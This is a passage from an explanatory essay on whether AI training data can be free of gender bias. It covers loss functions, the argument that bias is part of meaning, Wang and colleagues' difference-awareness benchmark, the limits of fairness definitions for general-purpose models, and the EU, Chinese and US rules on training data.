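Another researcher in the exchange, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, gave an example of a cause other than data. He argued that even if PULSE had learned from the whole American population, its output would still depend on how the training penalised errors. The best guess is the average if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median if the penalty is the size of the error.

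Training a program to minimize squared errors rather than absolute errors can create a gender gap in its pay predictions, even when the data is the same. Suppose a program learns from three men who earn $90,000, $100,000 and $170,000, and three women who earn $90,000, $100,000 and $110,000. If it minimizes squared errors, it predicts $120,000 for a man and $100,000 for a woman. If it minimizes absolute errors, it predicts $100,000 for both. The example doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, because they learn to predict words rather than salaries.

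Sara Hooker's *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) develops this argument. Hooker names two design choices that can reduce a model's accuracy for groups with few examples in the data: how long the model trains and whether it uses differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one person's data. This protects individuals, but it can also prevent the model from learning a pattern that appears in only a few records.

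Hooker also doubts that developers can usually repair the data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, she argues that they would have to know in advance which attributes cause harm and label those attributes completely and reliably. A developer can search the nurse sentences for "she" and "he", but nobody can label every career break, hobby and habit of phrasing that hints at gender in billions of web pages.

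A more radical criticism is that the word "bias" directs attention to the wrong problem. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2021) discusses Facebook's rule that users must use their real names. Facebook's software flagged names with several words or unusual capitalization because it treated Anglo-Western names as the norm. More varied training data would have reduced the errors, but Facebook would still have been deciding which names were real. Similarly, an employer could use a perfectly balanced chatbot to work out the lowest offer each applicant would accept.

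This criticism is strongest when the use itself is the problem. It is weaker in Emily's case, because she asked for the advice and would be better off if her name didn't affect it.

By 2025, the debate had moved from image datasets to general-purpose models. Raman and colleagues argue that developers can't ensure fairness by curating a dataset, because developers don't know what people will use the model for. A model trained to avoid racist language might be bad at finding racial covenants, the clauses in old American property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. Raman and colleagues still think companies should fix clear and egregious problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive, and fund research into which biases from pretraining remain in the finished product.

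After the controversy over Google's Gemini in 2024, LeCun went further than his critics and said in a podcast that nobody can build an unbiased AI system, because bias is subjective (Gairola, *Is It Possible To Make An Unbiased AI System?*). This is compatible with his earlier view, since better data can reduce a particular bias even if people never agree on what a neutral system would be.

### Are stereotypes part of what words mean?

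The most ambitious argument against bias-free data comes from Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who measured gender associations in word embeddings. They argue that a program learns stereotypes in the same way as it learns meaning, so nobody can remove all the stereotypes and leave the meaning intact. The argument has four steps:

1. A program learns what a word means from the words that appear around it.
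2. This process gives it harmless associations, accurate facts and prejudices alike.
3. Nothing in the numbers distinguishes a prejudice from the rest. People call an association a prejudice because of the harm it does.
4. Removing the associations therefore removes information. In the researchers' words, "eliminating bias is eliminating information".

They have good evidence for the second step. Besides linking women with family, their embeddings placed flowers closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. The same embeddings predicted what share of people with names such as Kelly or Jamie were women, with a correlation of 0.84. Few people would object to the association between flowers and pleasant words, and the predictions about names are useful to anyone studying old records.

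The third step is also convincing. Views of prejudice change over time and differ between cultures, so a dataset that passed every test today could fail one in 20 years. The researchers mention the stigma attached to mental illness, which also appears in embeddings, and ask who should decide whether it needs correcting.

The final step is less convincing, because it treats very different associations as equally necessary to meaning. Hal Daumé III, who studies language and computing, objected on the researchers' blog that "male" is not part of what "doctor" means, even if the two words often occur together. He added that if "meaning" covers every such correlation, then "bias is meaning" is true by definition and the experiments don't show it. Joanna Bryson, one of the researchers, conceded that it may be "going too far to say that all bias is meaning", but she still defended the underlying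 idea that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use.

If a developer removed bias by making the pronouns in the nurse sentences equal, a model could no longer infer from them that most nurses are women. It could still learn this from a sentence that says so, unless the developer had swapped that sentence too. Word embeddings can't store such a statement as a fact separate from the association, but a modern language model can answer questions about it. A chatbot may therefore lose less information than the systems that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues studied in 2016.

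The argument shows that a developer has to choose which associations to remove, that no algorithm can make this choice, and that removing associations indiscriminately makes the model lose knowledge. It doesn't show that removing a bias is impossible. Researchers have already weakened specific associations by retraining models, and in the more careful experiments the models lost little ability. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues even recommend choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible, which would make no sense if the choice of text didn't matter.

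One proposal is to leave the model's knowledge alone and change its behavior. People can know a stereotype and still decide to treat somebody fairly, and a machine might have a separate component that keeps stereotypes from affecting its decisions. Post-training now partly serves this purpose, though a stereotype that stays in the model may still affect some answers.

One experiment suggests that models trained on ordinary text don't inevitably produce biased output. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes how Rickman took 617 real long-term care records, changed only the gendered words, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively for men, but recast the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. The article attributes the difference between the models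 to their developers' training choices, which could mean the training text, the post-training or both.

### When ignoring a difference is the mistake

A model that treats women and men identically can still be wrong, for example if it ignores that the haemoglobin cutoff for anaemia differs between them. Wang and colleagues built a test of the ability to tell when groups should be treated differently, which they call difference awareness. The test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the rest.

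They separate questions of fact, such as which group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020, from questions of value, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit a group. They leave out a third type, such as asking a model to complete "The woman worked as...", because it's unclear whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. The nurse dataset has the same ambiguity.

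The test produces two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the "different" questions that the model gets right:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for one

Contextual awareness checks whether the model draws distinctions only where it should:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where the groups should be treated the same)

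Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between the groups in 700 of 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 300 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness and contextual awareness are both 0.70. Its developer then tells it to avoid bias, and the correct distinctions fall to 450 and the wrong ones to 100. Contextual awareness rises to 0.82 (450 ÷ 550), but difference awareness drops to 0.45. An older fairness test that counted only unwarranted distinctions would show a large improvement, because those fell from 300 to 100.

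Wang and colleagues found something similar in real models. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after being told to be fair, it answered that neither sex was. More capable models were better at contextual awareness but not at difference awareness. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also made them draw more distinctions where they shouldn't.

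The experiment changed prompts, but balancing a training dataset could have the same side effect. A model whose only training data on nurses was 500 "she" sentences and 500 "he" sentences might answer that neither sex is overrepresented in nursing.

Critics can fairly object to the questions that depend on values. One set counts extra effort to recruit an underrepresented group as the right answer, which an opponent of affirmative action would dispute. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that fit their own values instead of averaging all eight. They don't report results for gender separately, and they tested models from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's chatbots handle differences between women and men.

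### Fairness definitions and general-purpose models

Researchers had precise definitions of fairness long before chatbots, mostly for programs that make one kind of decision. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that none of these definitions can make a general-purpose model fair.

The simplest definition is unawareness, which means that the program is not given the person's gender. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants, although other columns may still reveal it. Text has no columns, so a developer would have to remove personal details from the sentences themselves. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, who "grew up in Portugal" and so had an easy time in South America. Without her nationality, the sentence no longer explains why the trip was easy.

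Other definitions compare results between groups, and whether a model meets them depends on the people it is used on. Suppose an employer uses a hiring program in two cities, and the program accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, whatever their gender.

| | City A, women | City A, men | City B, women | City B, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who are qualified | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
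| Qualified applicants accepted | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| All applicants accepted | 50% | 50% | 44% | 56% |
| Accepted applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% | 73% | 86% |

The same program satisfies three common definitions of fairness in City A but only one in City B. In City B, it makes errors at the same rate for both sexes (satisfying equalised odds), but it accepts women and men at different rates (violating demographic parity), and the women it accepts are not as likely to be qualified as the men it accepts are (violating calibration). A chatbot serves users in every city at once, and it also writes poems and emails, for which nobody can say what a "qualified" answer would be.

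Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would get the same result if their gender were different. It looks more promising because paired-prompt audits resemble it, but Anthis and colleagues argue that a realistic comparison would change more than the wording. If Emily had been born James, her education, jobs and career break might also have been different. Changing the name on her message tests whether the chatbot reacts to the name, which is useful to know but is only part of fairness.

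Anthis and colleagues also argue that corrections for one task can damage another. A lender may want a model that ignores gender, while a doctor needs one that takes pregnancy into account. Combining models that are each fair also doesn't necessarily produce a fair system.

Their title claims more than they prove, since they acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically, that someone may still devise a definition suited to general-purpose models, and that they did not measure how far existing definitions can be partly satisfied. People can also test a model for a particular use without a guarantee that covers every use. An employer, for example, can choose a definition, check whether a tool meets it for the employer's own applicants, and reject the tool if it doesn't. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluations of this kind, and Raman and colleagues would assign much of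 the work to the companies that deploy a model, since they know more about its users than the developer does.

### What the law asks of training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems. Raman and colleagues recount that early drafts called for data "free of errors and complete". The final version requires data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and free of errors only "to the best extent possible". Providers must also examine their datasets for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them, but the law does not require a dataset to be free of bias.

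These duties cover only certain uses. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists education and employment among the high-risk areas. A program that ranks CVs for an employer would normally count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that a user asks about her salary normally would not.

The duties also do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them for these areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 10.

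The amendments also affect how companies may look for bias. A company needs to know who belongs to each group to compare them, but European law restricts the use of sensitive personal data. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that companies may process such data to detect and correct bias only where this is "strictly necessary", and that the permission extends beyond high-risk systems. The sensitive categories include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex, so the restriction is a bigger obstacle to studying racial bias than gender bias.

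China's rules come closer to requiring data free of objectionable content. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective measures against discrimination, including sex discrimination, when they select training data and at later stages. Under a 2024 technical document, Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96% must be free of a list of risks that includes gender discrimination. A corpus in the same proportions as the nurse sentences would pass with a score of 99%, even though nine in ten of its nurses were women.

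The United States government has taken almost the opposite view of what needs correcting. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, that told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It counted the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output as a fault. The order covers government purchases and how models answer, and doesn't prescribe the contents of a training dataset. But if a developer changed 400 nurse sentences to reach an even split, a supporter of the order might say this added a bias, even if the developer saw it as removing one.

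Wang and colleagues object to some of the same output as the order does. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and Wang and colleagues open their paper with Gemini's depiction of Nazis as racially diverse. But they differ on questions of value. In Wang and colleagues' test, a model scores higher if it supports extra efforts to recruit underrepresented groups, while the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour.
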